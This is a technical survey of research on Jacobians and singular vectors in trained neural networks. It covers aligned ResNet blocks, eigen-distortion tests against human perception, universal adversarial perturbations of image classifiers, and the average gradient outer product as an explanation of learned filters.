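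Equal gains also contradict the 1/*i* law because they make the steps grow exponentially, as in the example with a constant gain of 0.5. Li and Papyan's explanation is that the theorem describes Jacobians at the class boundary. When they measured Jacobians there instead of at training images, they found exponential growth. So the theorem helps explain the alignment and the low rank, but not the equal spacing at training images.

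### Small networks and strong weight decay

Li and Papyan present alignment as a property of ResNets that generalise well. The test accuracies (in percent) are uneven:

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 98.9 | 90.9 | 58.3 | 30.4 | 42.6 |
| Convolutional | 99.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| Convolutional, two resolutions | 99.6 | 92.8 | 87.3 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

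The slope of 0.992 comes from the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, which classifies 60% of test images correctly. Guessing would score 10%, so the network has learned a good deal, but a network can evidently show the pattern very clearly without classifying well. The Jacobians come from training images, which the network has fitted closely, and Li and Papyan caution that other data might give different results.

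Li and Papyan used a weight decay of 0.1 for the convolutional networks and 0.01 or 0.05 for the fully connected ones. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005, 200 times smaller than 0.1. The network's final-layer features still had ten prominent directions, one per class. Some low-rank structure therefore doesn't require strong weight decay, although this result is about features rather than Jacobians. Li and Papyan report that strong weight decay strengthens the alignment without harming accuracy, so their clearest results may depend on it.

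The ordinary ResNets of Rothauge and colleagues suggest as much. If each block added something along only ten or so directions, nearly all the singular values of the full block would be exactly 1, or 0 where the final ReLU is off. Instead, an appreciable number were above 1, and the plateau at 1 narrowed in the last third of the network, so these blocks evidently change many directions. This doesn't directly conflict with Li and Papyan, since they claim low rank only for fully connected networks, and Rothauge and colleagues didn't compare singular vectors between blocks. Still, the spectra give no sign that an ordinary ResNet is as simple as the two-class calculation.

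Language models, which are much larger and also have skip connections in their transformer blocks, provide better support for the alignment. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) applied the same test to more than 30 of them in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. The leading singular vectors matched across depth in the trained models but not in untrained ones, and models with stronger alignment scored higher on benchmarks (R² = 0.8). Alignment and test accuracy also rose together as small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, but this is weaker evidence because many other things change during training.

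The straight, evenly spaced paths carried over less well to language models. Aubry and colleagues' line-shape score, which equals 1 for a perfectly straight path, averaged 4.25 in the trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones, so training straightened the paths but left them far from straight. The representations also grew exponentially with depth in most of the models. Shared singular vectors therefore seem to be the more general finding, and equal steps may be specific to the ResNets that Li and Papyan trained.

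### Why a few directions dominate

*Neural Expansion* (2026), a paper on why networks generalise, studies low-rank Jacobians across almost the whole network rather than one block. It reports that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian from the pixels to the layer just before the classifier typically has only 10 to 15 sizeable singular values, although the input has 3,072 dimensions.

The contrast between 15 and 3,072 is somewhat misleading, because the rank can't exceed the number of units in that last layer. A standard ResNet-20 has 64 units there, so at most 64 singular values could be non-zero, whatever the network had learned. *Neural Expansion* doesn't name the CIFAR-10 network or define "sizeable", and the appendix it cites for the range of 10 to 15 describes a fully connected MNIST network. That network had 512 non-zero singular values, the maximum for its 512 units. The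 range is plausible for a ten-class problem but isn't a precise measurement.

One possible cause is depth. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, fix the activation pattern, so the Jacobian is a product of masked weight matrices. For random weights, they prove that the *k*-th singular value grows or shrinks roughly as $e^{\gamma_kL}$ over *L* layers, with a different rate $\gamma_k$ for each of the leading values. The ratio of the second to the first is about $e^{-(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)L}$, which tends to zero as layers are added.

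They also prove that separation causes alignment. If a matrix *A* has one dominant singular value, it squashes a sphere into a long, thin shape. The output of *AB* then lies mostly along the long axis of that shape, whatever the earlier matrix *B* is. The last part of a deep network therefore largely determines the leading output vectors of the whole network.

At realistic depths, however, random weights separate the singular values slowly. With 128 units per layer and half of them off, the formula in Haas and colleagues gives a difference of only about 0.008 between the two leading rates, which lowers the ratio by about 8% over ten layers. In their trained ten-layer MNIST network, the singular values split into two clusters, so training seems to cause much of the separation. They don't prove that it must, because their analysis of training assumes separation and alignment and keeps the masks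 fixed. Their main results also concern networks without skip connections and compare long chains of layers, not single blocks. These differences explain why they can find alignment in an untrained network, while Li and Papyan found none.

A second explanation starts from how training changes the weights. In *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026), Kang, Richards and Sabatini consider the Jacobian of the output with respect to one layer's activations, *x*. The layer above has weights *W*, and for each example gradient descent changes them by an amount proportional to

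$$\delta\,x^{T},$$

where δ is the error signal sent back to that layer. Every row of this change is a multiple of *x*. After many examples, the rows of *W* are a mixture of the activations seen in training plus whatever remains of the random starting weights. The rows of the Jacobian are combinations of the rows of *W*, so they should point mostly in directions along which the activations vary.

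Kang and colleagues confirmed this in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. As training went on, a fairly small number of the activations' principal components accounted for much of the Jacobian. Describing the Jacobian still took substantially more components than describing the activations, so directions in which the activations vary little can matter a lot to the output. The same caution applies to the small singular values of a single layer.

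They also used the finding to train a network with an estimate of its Jacobian, which they obtained by adding random noise to the activations and observing how the output changed. Noise restricted to the main directions of the activations worked much better than noise in all directions, and it nearly matched ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The main directions therefore contain most of the information about the Jacobian that is needed for training.

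The same reasoning may explain why the blocks of a ResNet align. Each block changes its input only slightly, so neighbouring blocks receive similar activations, and the skip connections send them similar error signals. Updates computed from those activations and signals would give the blocks similar input and output vectors. Kang and colleagues didn't study residual blocks, so this remains a conjecture, but unlike the theorem on free Jacobians, it is based on how networks are trained.

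### Recognising a class or amplifying a decision

In the two-class calculation, the aligned blocks scale the component along *u* from *c* to *kc*. This increases its magnitude but never changes its sign, which determines the class. If the calculation describes the network well, the class is already determined before the aligned blocks begin.

Those blocks still help to lower the training loss, which keeps falling as the score of the correct class rises, even for images that the network already classifies correctly. Spreading the amplification over many blocks also keeps the penalty on it small. In the model with free Jacobians, multiplying a signal by ten in one block requires a gain of 9, with a penalty of 81, the square of the gain. Ten blocks with gains of about 0.26 achieve the same amplification with a total penalty of about 0.67. The differences between images of the same class stay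 the same size while the class signal grows, which fits with neural collapse.

Li and Papyan reach a similar view by comparing a ResNet to a set of conveyor belts, one for each class, which carry representations forward at constant speed. In this analogy, an image is misclassified when it is placed on the wrong belt in the first few layers. They suggest that researchers pay more attention to those layers.

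Two other results support late amplification. Rothauge and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 images slightly so that the network misclassified them, and followed the change through the blocks. The change grew sharply at the end of the network, where it lined up with the top singular vector of the last block. Random changes of the same size shrank over the last third of the network. The last block thus strongly amplifies any part of its input that lies along its top singular vector, including adversarial changes.

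In *Neural Expansion*, the five leading input singular vectors often contained 80% to 95% of the loss gradient, but typically only 20% to 40% of the difference between two real images. The leading vectors therefore give the most efficient ways to raise or lower an image's score. Most of what distinguishes that image from another lies outside them, and the network has to ignore or process that part too.

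Researchers could test the amplification account directly by deleting some of the aligned blocks from a trained network. If those blocks only amplify, the network should become less confident but give most images the same label. Li and Papyan propose a related experiment in which a single block, applied repeatedly, replaces the aligned blocks. If either test succeeded, we would have a simple and accurate description of the later part of the network. To learn how the network tells a cat from a dog, we would still have to explain the early blocks, where the singular vectors have not yet aligned.

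## Testing Jacobian directions against human perception and classification errors

The leading singular vectors of a trained ResNet's blocks match one another, but this only describes the network's own matrices. Two papers from 2017 applied a stricter test by checking whether singular vectors predict anything beyond the matrix they came from. One measured whether people can see the image changes that a model's Jacobian amplifies most and least. The other computed a pattern from a few dozen images and checked whether it changed a network's answers on thousands of others.

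### From singular values to visibility

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, treat a network layer as if it were a person's visual system. Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's responses to an image *x*, and *J* the Jacobian at *x*. Adding a faint pattern α*u*, where *u* has length 1 and α is its strength, changes the responses by about α*Ju*. The size of that change is

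$$\alpha\,\|Ju\|=\alpha\sqrt{u^{T}J^{T}J\,u}.$$

If random noise of equal strength disturbs every response, an ideal observer can detect the pattern once this change exceeds some fixed amount β. The detection threshold is therefore β/‖*Ju*‖. The eigenvectors of $J^TJ$ are the input singular vectors $v_i$ of *J*, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values $s_i^2$, so the threshold along $v_i$ is β/$s_i$. The top singular vector should be the easiest change to see and the bottom one the hardest. The paper calls these two patterns eigen-distortions.

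For the small network without its final sum, at the input (3, 1, 2), $J^TJ$ has eigenvalues 2, 0 and 0. The most noticeable change is in the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. Small changes that alter only the third number, or raise the first two equally, should be invisible.

The net bias doesn't affect this calculation, so the test avoids the problem that constants supply most of a classifier's score.

In *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, Zhou, Chun and colleagues (2023) estimate that measuring one person's thresholds in every direction would take about 10,000 hours for a single image of 100 by 100 pixels, even if human sensitivity involved only 30 independent directions. Berardino and colleagues measured thresholds in only the two extreme directions.

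### Measuring what people can see

The researchers computed the two patterns for each of six photographs. On every trial, an observer saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. After 120 trials per pattern at varying strengths, they estimated the strength at which the observer was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

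A model's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds, averaged over images and observers:

$$D=\operatorname{mean}\,\log\frac{T_{\text{least}}}{T_{\text{most}}}.$$

Two random patterns would be about equally hard to see, giving a *D* near 0. *D* would be largest for a model whose extreme patterns were also the easiest and hardest for people to see. Such a model could still be wrong about every direction in between, so a high *D* is weaker evidence that a model matches human vision than a low *D* is that it doesn't.

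### VGG-16 and models of early vision

In a test with ten observers, the early layers of VGG-16 predicted human sensitivity better than the deeper ones. The patterns that a layer's Jacobian predicted to be most noticeable became easier for people to see with depth, as they should if deeper layers model human perception better. But the patterns predicted to be least noticeable generally became easier to see too, so the deep layers were poor at identifying changes that people miss, though fairly good at identifying changes that stand out.

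Berardino and colleagues suggest that training or the architecture may have made the network insensitive to things that people see. The deepest layer they tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some directions must have a singular value of zero. Under the model, many patterns are therefore equally the least noticeable, and the one that power iteration returns depends on its random starting image. The test is still fair because the Jacobian gives all of these patterns a gain of zero.

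Another possible cause is that a pattern strong enough for people to see also switches many ReLUs on or off, so the layer responds to it even though the Jacobian predicts no response. In that case the error would be in the linear map rather than the network. Running the network on each distorted image at the human threshold would distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers next compared models trained on human ratings of distorted photographs. One was a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, and another was VGG-16 with 13 adjustable weights on its layers. The third, On-Off, had only 12 parameters. It imitates the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. Its filters compare each spot with its surroundings, and it then divides the results by the local brightness and contrast, an operation called gain control.

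All three models predicted held-out ratings well, with correlations of 0.86 for the convolutional network, 0.84 for the reweighted VGG-16 and 0.82 for On-Off. When 19 observers viewed the eigen-distortions, the order reversed. On-Off did much better than the other two, which did somewhat worse than even the early layers of VGG-16. Two simpler versions of On-Off that kept some gain control also beat every VGG-16 layer.

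*Visibility of eigen-distortions of hierarchical models* (Berardino, Laparra and colleagues, 2017) gives figures from a pilot with one observer, using base-2 logarithms. The last column converts *D* into a ratio of thresholds.

| Model trained on human ratings | Correlation with held-out ratings | *D* | Threshold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-Off | 0.83 | 8.57 | 380 |
| Convolutional, batch normalisation | 0.86 | 3.68 | 13 |
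| Convolutional, local normalisation | 0.86 | 2.19 | 4.6 |

The observer needed 380 times as much of On-Off's least noticeable pattern as of its most noticeable one. The exact ratios are uncertain because there was only one observer, but the gap is very large for models with nearly equal correlations. The held-out ratings came from the same database as the training data, whereas the eigen-distortions are the extremes among all possible small changes, including kinds missing from the database.

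### One pattern for many images

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, tested singular vectors on the networks themselves. Each image has its own Jacobian, but they looked for one pattern that would strongly change a hidden layer's responses to 64 photographs at once. They used a generalised singular vector, which limits the largest change to any pixel rather than the pattern's total length.

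They then added the pattern to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The most effective pattern for each network changed ResNet-50's answers on 44% of the photographs, VGG-16's on 52% and VGG-19's on 60%. These percentages include changes from one wrong label to another. For VGG-19, a pattern computed from only 16 photographs still changed 56% of the answers. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) continues this line of work.

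This is evidence that the local maps have something in common. For any set of images,

$$\max_{\|v\|=1}\operatorname{mean}_x\|J_xv\|^2\;\le\;\operatorname{mean}_x\max_{\|v\|=1}\|J_xv\|^2 .$$

The left side uses one pattern for all the images, while the right side uses the best pattern for each. If 64 Jacobians each had a single non-zero singular value, all equally large, and their input directions were orthogonal, the left side would be only 1/64 of the right, and a pattern computed from these images would have no particular effect on new ones. The results on 50,000 photographs rule out anything so extreme. Many of the Jacobians must strongly amplify some of the same directions, even though each is exact only in its own linear region.

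Some of this sharing is unavoidable, because only the masks differ between images. Before the first ReLU, the matrix is the same for every image, and a few layers later only a few masks can make it vary.

More surprisingly, the patterns also worked across networks. A pattern computed for one of the three networks changed between 38% and 60% of another's answers, although the networks had different weights. Khrulkov and Oseledets note that many of the patterns look like repeated edges. They suggest that all three networks learn to detect edges in their early layers, so a pattern full of false edges disrupts them all. This explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on how the patterns look.

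The size of a singular value was a poor guide to how many answers its pattern changed. Within a network, the layer with the largest singular value didn't always produce the pattern that changed the most. As with single layers, rescaling the weights can alter the singular values without changing any answer.

Sensitivity to small changes doesn't require training either. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights usually have it. For an input of *d* numbers, a change of about 1/√*d* of the input's length, times a constant that depends on the architecture, is typically enough to flip a two-class answer. For a million numbers, 1/√*d* is a thousandth. The proof bounds each layer's singular values by splitting the layer into waves, much like the fast method for single layers. It covers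 smooth versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself. So the existence of a direction that changes an answer is little evidence of what a network has learned. Transfer between separately trained networks is better evidence, since there is no obvious reason for two sets of random filters to share their sensitive directions.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, tested transfer with more controls, on small networks trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged $J^TJ$ over the images of a class for two groups of networks and took the directions in which the groups differed most. They turned these directions into slight image deformations and tried them on new images and held-out networks. The deformations separated the two groups with a score of 1.10, compared with 0.43 for random contrasts and 0.03 with shuffled group labels. The directions therefore captured a difference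 that carried over to new images and networks. The study didn't test whether people could see this difference.

### Fidelity to the network and meaning to a person

A direction can describe a network correctly without corresponding to anything people see or use. Khrulkov and Oseledets tested the description by adding their patterns to images, which changed the network's answers. They call the patterns nearly imperceptible because no pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, but they didn't measure visibility. A limit on pixel values can't replace that measurement, because some patterns are much harder to see than others. In the pilot with On-Off, one pattern needed 380 times the strength of another before the observer could see it.

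Berardino and colleagues tested whether a network's singular vectors match human perception. A deep layer of VGG-16 failed this test, but that doesn't show that the decomposition is wrong, because the singular vectors may still have described the layer accurately, at least for very small changes. A good match also wouldn't show that the network relies on the same features as people.

Recognising something in a pattern also isn't enough to predict how it will change a network's classification. Some of Khrulkov and Oseledets' patterns have visible edges, but few people would guess that adding one of these patterns to an image of mashed potato makes VGG-19 label it as a flatworm.

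*Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) divides a medical image into a part along the directions to which the classifier is most sensitive and a remainder. A two-class classifier has only one such direction, the one that changes the difference between the two class scores fastest. The paper advises reading the two parts as showing higher and lower local sensitivity. A doctor who sees a lesion in the higher-sensitivity part would need separate evidence that the classifier responds to lesions.

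### Current vision models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the threshold measurements with the singular vectors of a current vision model. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) has the closest method, which finds the two image changes whose relative visibility differs most across a set of models. AlexNet's layers were more sensitive to changes in textured areas and ResNet-50's to changes in smooth ones, a difference that held across 100 photographs. Adding these changes to images altered one network's labels much more than the other's, so the directions captured a real difference in how the networks behave. When the researchers compared a vision transformer with EfficientNet, a convolutional network, the change that affected the transformer more contained a grid matching the patches into which the transformer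 divides the image. They also compared four models of early vision with human perception, but only by eye and without measuring thresholds.

*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 image encoders with standard patterns such as faint stripes. People see stripes best at about two to four cycles per degree of visual angle, and none of the encoders reproduced the human sensitivity curve. The encoders agreed better with people on masking, where a background pattern hides a fainter one. DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, was closest to human vision overall.

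Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, seem to contradict the result for VGG-16, but the two experiments used different methods and could both be right. Kamao, Ono and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes and measured how well people noticed changes to its texture statistics. People were less sensitive to changes based on the first layer than to those based on later layers, which the researchers interpret as a poorer match in early processing. Their directions were statistical components of the network's activity rather than singular vectors. They also scaled each direction by how much it varies across photographs, whereas Berardino and colleagues measured changes in pixels.

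*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted photographs, found that the best models match or slightly beat human observers in accuracy. But *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that one person's errors on distorted images predict another person's errors better than almost any model's do. Both studies used hand-chosen distortions, which may miss the directions in which a model and a person differ most.

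Repeating the 2017 experiment would now take less work. The original method requires two thresholds per image for each model, so comparing 45 encoders takes 90 thresholds per image. The method of Feather and colleagues needs only two per image for a first comparison of all 45. Researchers could then discard the models furthest from human vision and compute a new pair of changes for the rest.

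## Averaging over many images to explain the learned weights

A Jacobian describes a network only near one image. But Khrulkov and Oseledets found single patterns that changed a network's answers on thousands of photographs, so a network can be sensitive to the same pattern in many images. An average over many images could show which patterns matter across a whole dataset. It might also explain the learned filters, which are the same for every image.

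### The average gradient outer product

Let $J(x_i)$ be the Jacobian at the *i*-th of *n* images. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) defines the average gradient outer product (AGOP) as

$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(x_i)^{T}J(x_i).$$

If the network has one output, *J* is a single row, the gradient *g*, and each term is the outer product $gg^{T}$. For a pattern *v* of length 1,

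$$v^{T}Av=\frac1n\sum_i\|J(x_i)\,v\|^2 ,$$

so the top eigenvector of *A* is the pattern to which the output is most sensitive on average.

Explaining a convolutional filter requires an AGOP for patches. We treat each patch of the layer's input as a separate input and compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to it. The patch AGOP is the sum of the outer products of these gradients with themselves, over all positions and images. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, it is a 27×27 matrix.

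If $W$ is the layer's small matrix, with one filter per row, then $W^{T}W$ has the same size, and its eigenvectors are the layer's input singular vectors. Apart from a constant factor, it is also the covariance of the filters, measured from zero instead of from their mean.

### Two images and no preferred direction

Consider a network that computes ReLU(*x*₁) + ReLU(*x*₂) for images of two pixels. The image (1, −1) turns on only the first unit, so the gradient is (1, 0). The image (−1, 1) turns on only the second, and the gradient is (0, 1). The AGOP of the two images is

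$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\frac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each image alone is easy to explain, because the network responds to one pixel and ignores the other. The AGOP does not single out any direction, because every pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1/2. A network that responded to the sum of the pixels in one image and to their difference in the other, with gradients (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, would have the same AGOP. So would a linear network with the two outputs *x*₁/√2 and *x*₂/√2, which applies the same map to every image.

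More images can make the average misleading. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, analyse the same network with all four combinations of signs equally common. When both pixels are positive the gradient is (1, 1), and when both are negative it is zero. The AGOP is then

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its top eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, although neither filter has that pattern.

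Averaging gives one matrix for the whole dataset. If an eigenvalue of that matrix is zero, the output is insensitive to small changes along the corresponding pattern at every image in the set. But the average doesn't show which images use which pattern, or whether the pattern raises or lowers the output. It also leaves out the net bias, because adding a constant to a function doesn't change its AGOP, as Tansley and colleagues point out.

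### The convolutional feature ansatz

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) that training makes $W^{T}W$ proportional to the patch AGOP in every convolutional layer. They call this the convolutional neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess to be tested). The ansatz extends a proposal for fully connected networks from *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). If the ansatz is right, the filters pick out the patterns in a patch that most affect the output.

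They tested the ansatz on AlexNet and all the standard VGG and ResNet models, pretrained on ImageNet. The entries of the two matrices had a correlation above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, and in many layers of the other networks. The correlations were lower in ResNets with random weights, and the trained filter covariances were far from the initial ones, so the match doesn't come from the initial weights. The correlations were also consistently high in a smaller network trained on five other datasets.

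Some of the agreement is unavoidable, however. Let *p* be a patch and *g* the gradient of the output with respect to the filter responses *Wp*. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the patch is $W^{T}g$, so the patch AGOP equals

$$W^{T}KW,$$

where *K* is the sum of $gg^{T}$ over patches and images. Whatever *K* is, this matrix can't contain a pattern that the filters ignore. The ansatz holds exactly if *K* is a multiple of the identity, which would mean that the rest of the network is equally sensitive to every filter and that these sensitivities are uncorrelated. The comparison with random weights is therefore essential, and the increase during training is better evidence than the 0.9 itself.

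Beaglehole and colleagues also prove the ansatz for one step of gradient descent, starting with all filters at zero. After that step, every filter is a multiple of the same pattern, which is a sum of training patches weighted by their labels. Both matrices are then built from that pattern alone, so they are proportional. The proof doesn't cover later steps, when the filters develop different patterns.

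Later papers allow a power *s*, so that $W^{T}W$ is proportional to $A^{s}$, commonly with *s* = 1/2. Tansley and colleagues prove that in a network of *L* linear layers the power for the first layer is 1/*L*, provided that neighbouring layers start out balanced. With two layers, balanced means that $W_2^{T}W_2=W_1W_1^{T}$, and therefore

$$A=W_1^{T}W_2^{T}W_2W_1=(W_1^{T}W_1)^2 .$$

Weight decay brings unbalanced layers into balance over time, so the starting weights matter less and plain proportionality would be wrong for the early layers of a linear network. For a convolutional network, high correlations can't show which power is right, because a matrix can correlate strongly with its own square. The diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, has a correlation of 0.96 with its square.

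### Learning features without backpropagation

The ansatz relates two properties of a trained network. To test whether the AGOP can produce features, Beaglehole and colleagues used it in a different kind of model, a kernel machine. A kernel machine predicts a new image's label from how similar the image is to each training image. The similarity formula is normally fixed, so the machine doesn't learn which patterns to look for.

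Their method, ConvRFM, first fits a kernel machine that compares images patch by patch. It then computes the patch AGOP, *M*, of the fitted predictor and replaces the ordinary product $p^{T}q$ of two patches in the kernel formula with $p^{T}Mq$. This makes the comparison more sensitive to patterns that affected the first predictor. The method then refits the machine and repeats the process. It computes gradients of the fitted predictor, but never sends an error signal back through layers to adjust their weights.

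On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the leading eigenvectors of *M* looked like edge detectors at various orientations. The same matrix also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. A deeper version, Deep ConvRFM, draws random filters with covariance *M*, passes the images through them and a nonlinear unit, and repeats the procedure on the result. The table gives test accuracy in percent. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

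| Dataset | Fixed kernel | ConvRFM | Deep ConvRFM | Three-layer convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 81.4 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 84.5 |
| GTSRB | 91.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| EMNIST | 86.0 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 29.8 |

The method clearly helped on SVHN, and it helped a great deal with handwritten digits placed at random on a noisy background, where fixed kernels do badly because they can't suppress the noise. It gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. The small network did worse than the fixed kernel on those two datasets, so perhaps neither method could learn useful features there at that size. But a full-sized convolutional network in the same study reached 95% on CIFAR-10, and the AGOP produced nothing comparable. Scaling the method up is slow, since computing one of the stronger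 kernels for CIFAR-10 takes 300 to 500 hours on a graphics processor.

Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that the AGOP is the mathematical origin of edge detectors in convolutional networks. The experiment shows that edge detectors can arise without backpropagation. However, the images may be partly responsible for them, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and edge-like patterns account for much of the variation in small patches. Repeating the experiment with shuffled labels would show how much the classification task contributes.

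Recursive feature machines, the general form of this method, are now used outside vision. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists uses in monitoring and steering AI models and in making predictions from tables of data.

Theorists have also begun to work out when the method succeeds. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that when a target depends on only a few directions in the input, the AGOP can find them even if the first fit captures only the simplest part of the target. The method still needs enough data. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, show this for a quadratic target of this kind with *d* inputs. With far fewer than *d*² training examples (a million for 1,000 inputs), the directions the AGOP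 emphasises have almost no overlap with the right ones.

### Where the match fails

In the two-pixel network with all four sign combinations, the filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $W^{T}W$ is the identity. No power of the AGOP is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails even though the network computes its target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues then add a third filter, (1, 1), whose output the network multiplies by zero. This makes $W^{T}W$ proportional to the AGOP, which shows that a perfect match can depend on a filter that has no effect on the network's output.

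Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, constructed a more extreme failure. Their target is 0.02*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄, and all but about one in 100,000 training examples are the same input, (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient at that input is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two coordinates. The term *x*₃*x*₄ has a much larger coefficient, so computing it takes larger weights, and $W^{T}W$ is concentrated on the last two coordinates. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was below 0.07.

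The dataset is artificial, but something similar could happen in an image classifier. A filter for a rare object may need large weights but would barely affect an average over ordinary photographs.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also derive an equation that has to hold. Let $h_i$ be a layer's input for the *i*-th example and $\delta_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. When training with weight decay λ has converged, the total gradient is zero:

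$$\lambda W+\frac1n\sum_i\delta_i h_i^{T}=0 .$$

Multiplying by $W^{T}$ and rearranging gives

$$W^{T}W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i\,(W^{T}\delta_i)\,h_i^{T}.$$

Here $W^{T}\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. The filters therefore depend on both the inputs and the network's sensitivity to them, whereas the AGOP contains only the sensitivity. In the example with four inputs, the right side of this equation had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with $W^{T}W$. In five-layer fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did. But the match was poor for most of training, because the equation applies only once training has converged.

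The equation also helps explain why the AGOP usually works. Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that, for a common family of kernel machines, the two formulas differ only in their measure of similarity between pairs of training examples. When they trained such a machine on modular arithmetic, the two measures were almost proportional (R² = 0.987). They did not test convolutional networks, so their work supports the convolutional ansatz only indirectly.

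### Comparing networks trained from different starting points

If the filter covariance captures what a layer has learned, two networks trained from different random weights should have the same covariance. We can't check this by comparing the two matrices entry by entry, because the channels of the two networks don't correspond. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) solves this by rotating one network's activations to match the other's.

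Suppose one network represents two images as (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), and another represents them as (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The second pair is the first pair rotated, so in both networks the vectors have length 1 and their inner product is 0.96. In the next layer, a weight vector of (1, 0) in the first network and one of (0.8, 0.6) in the second network both give 1 for the first image and 0.96 for the second image.

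Guth and colleagues argue that wide networks should differ mainly by such rotations. The inner product of two images' activations in a layer is a sum over the layer's neurons. If the neurons' weights are independent draws from one distribution, then with suitable scaling this sum approaches a fixed value as the layer gets wider, regardless of which weights were drawn.

To find the best rotation, they run the same images through both networks. Let $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ be the activations of the two networks at some layer, averaged below over the images *x*. An SVD gives the rotation *R* that brings $R\phi'(x)$ closest to $\phi(x)$:

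$$\operatorname{mean}_x\,\phi(x)\,\phi'(x)^{T}=USV^{T},\qquad R=UV^{T}.$$

They then rotate the filter covariance $C'$ of the next layer in the second network to get $RC'R^{T}$, and compare the result with the covariance $C$ in the first. The rotation is computed only from the activations, so it does not guarantee that the weights will match.

Most of these tests used scattering networks, which are convolutional networks whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets. Training sets only the weights that mix channels. On CIFAR-10, the aligned activations of such networks grew more alike in every layer as the width increased. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the same happened in most layers, but in the last few the remaining difference was about as large as the activations.

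Comparing covariances takes more computation, so Guth and colleagues used scattering networks with only three hidden layers. The aligned covariances converged as the networks got wider. In the layer the researchers examined, about 30 of 128 directions were enough to preserve accuracy, and networks trained from different starting points shared these directions.

In a deeper scattering network, the principal components of a layer's input described the filter covariance nearly as well as the covariance's own eigenvectors, especially in early layers. Computing those components requires no labels beyond those used to train the earlier layers. This supports the suspicion that edge detectors depend heavily on the images as well as on the task.

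### Drawing new weights

The rainbow model treats a trained layer as a random draw:

$$W_j=G_j\,C_j^{1/2}R_{j-1}.$$

The entries of $G_j$ are independent Gaussian random numbers, $C_j$ is the learned covariance, and $R_{j-1}$ is the rotation that aligns the previous layer with the reference network. The covariance discards most input patterns, and the random filters then mix the remaining ones in many ways before the nonlinear unit. (The name comes from the term "coloured" for random numbers with a covariance other than the identity.)

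Guth and colleagues tested the model by replacing the trained weights. They measured the covariances of one trained scattering network with seven hidden layers and used them to draw a new first layer. They then ran the training images through this layer, found the rotation that aligned its activations with the original network's, drew the second layer, and repeated these steps for the remaining layers. The original network scored 92% on CIFAR-10. The new one scored 85%, or 89% after they retrained the final classifier.

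This is strong evidence that the exact weights of individual neurons matter little in these networks. However, the procedure uses the original network's activations and final classifier as well as the covariances, and the error rate still rises from 8% to 15%. Guth and colleagues note that most fixed convolutional kernels score below 83% accuracy, although one reaches 90% without any learned features.

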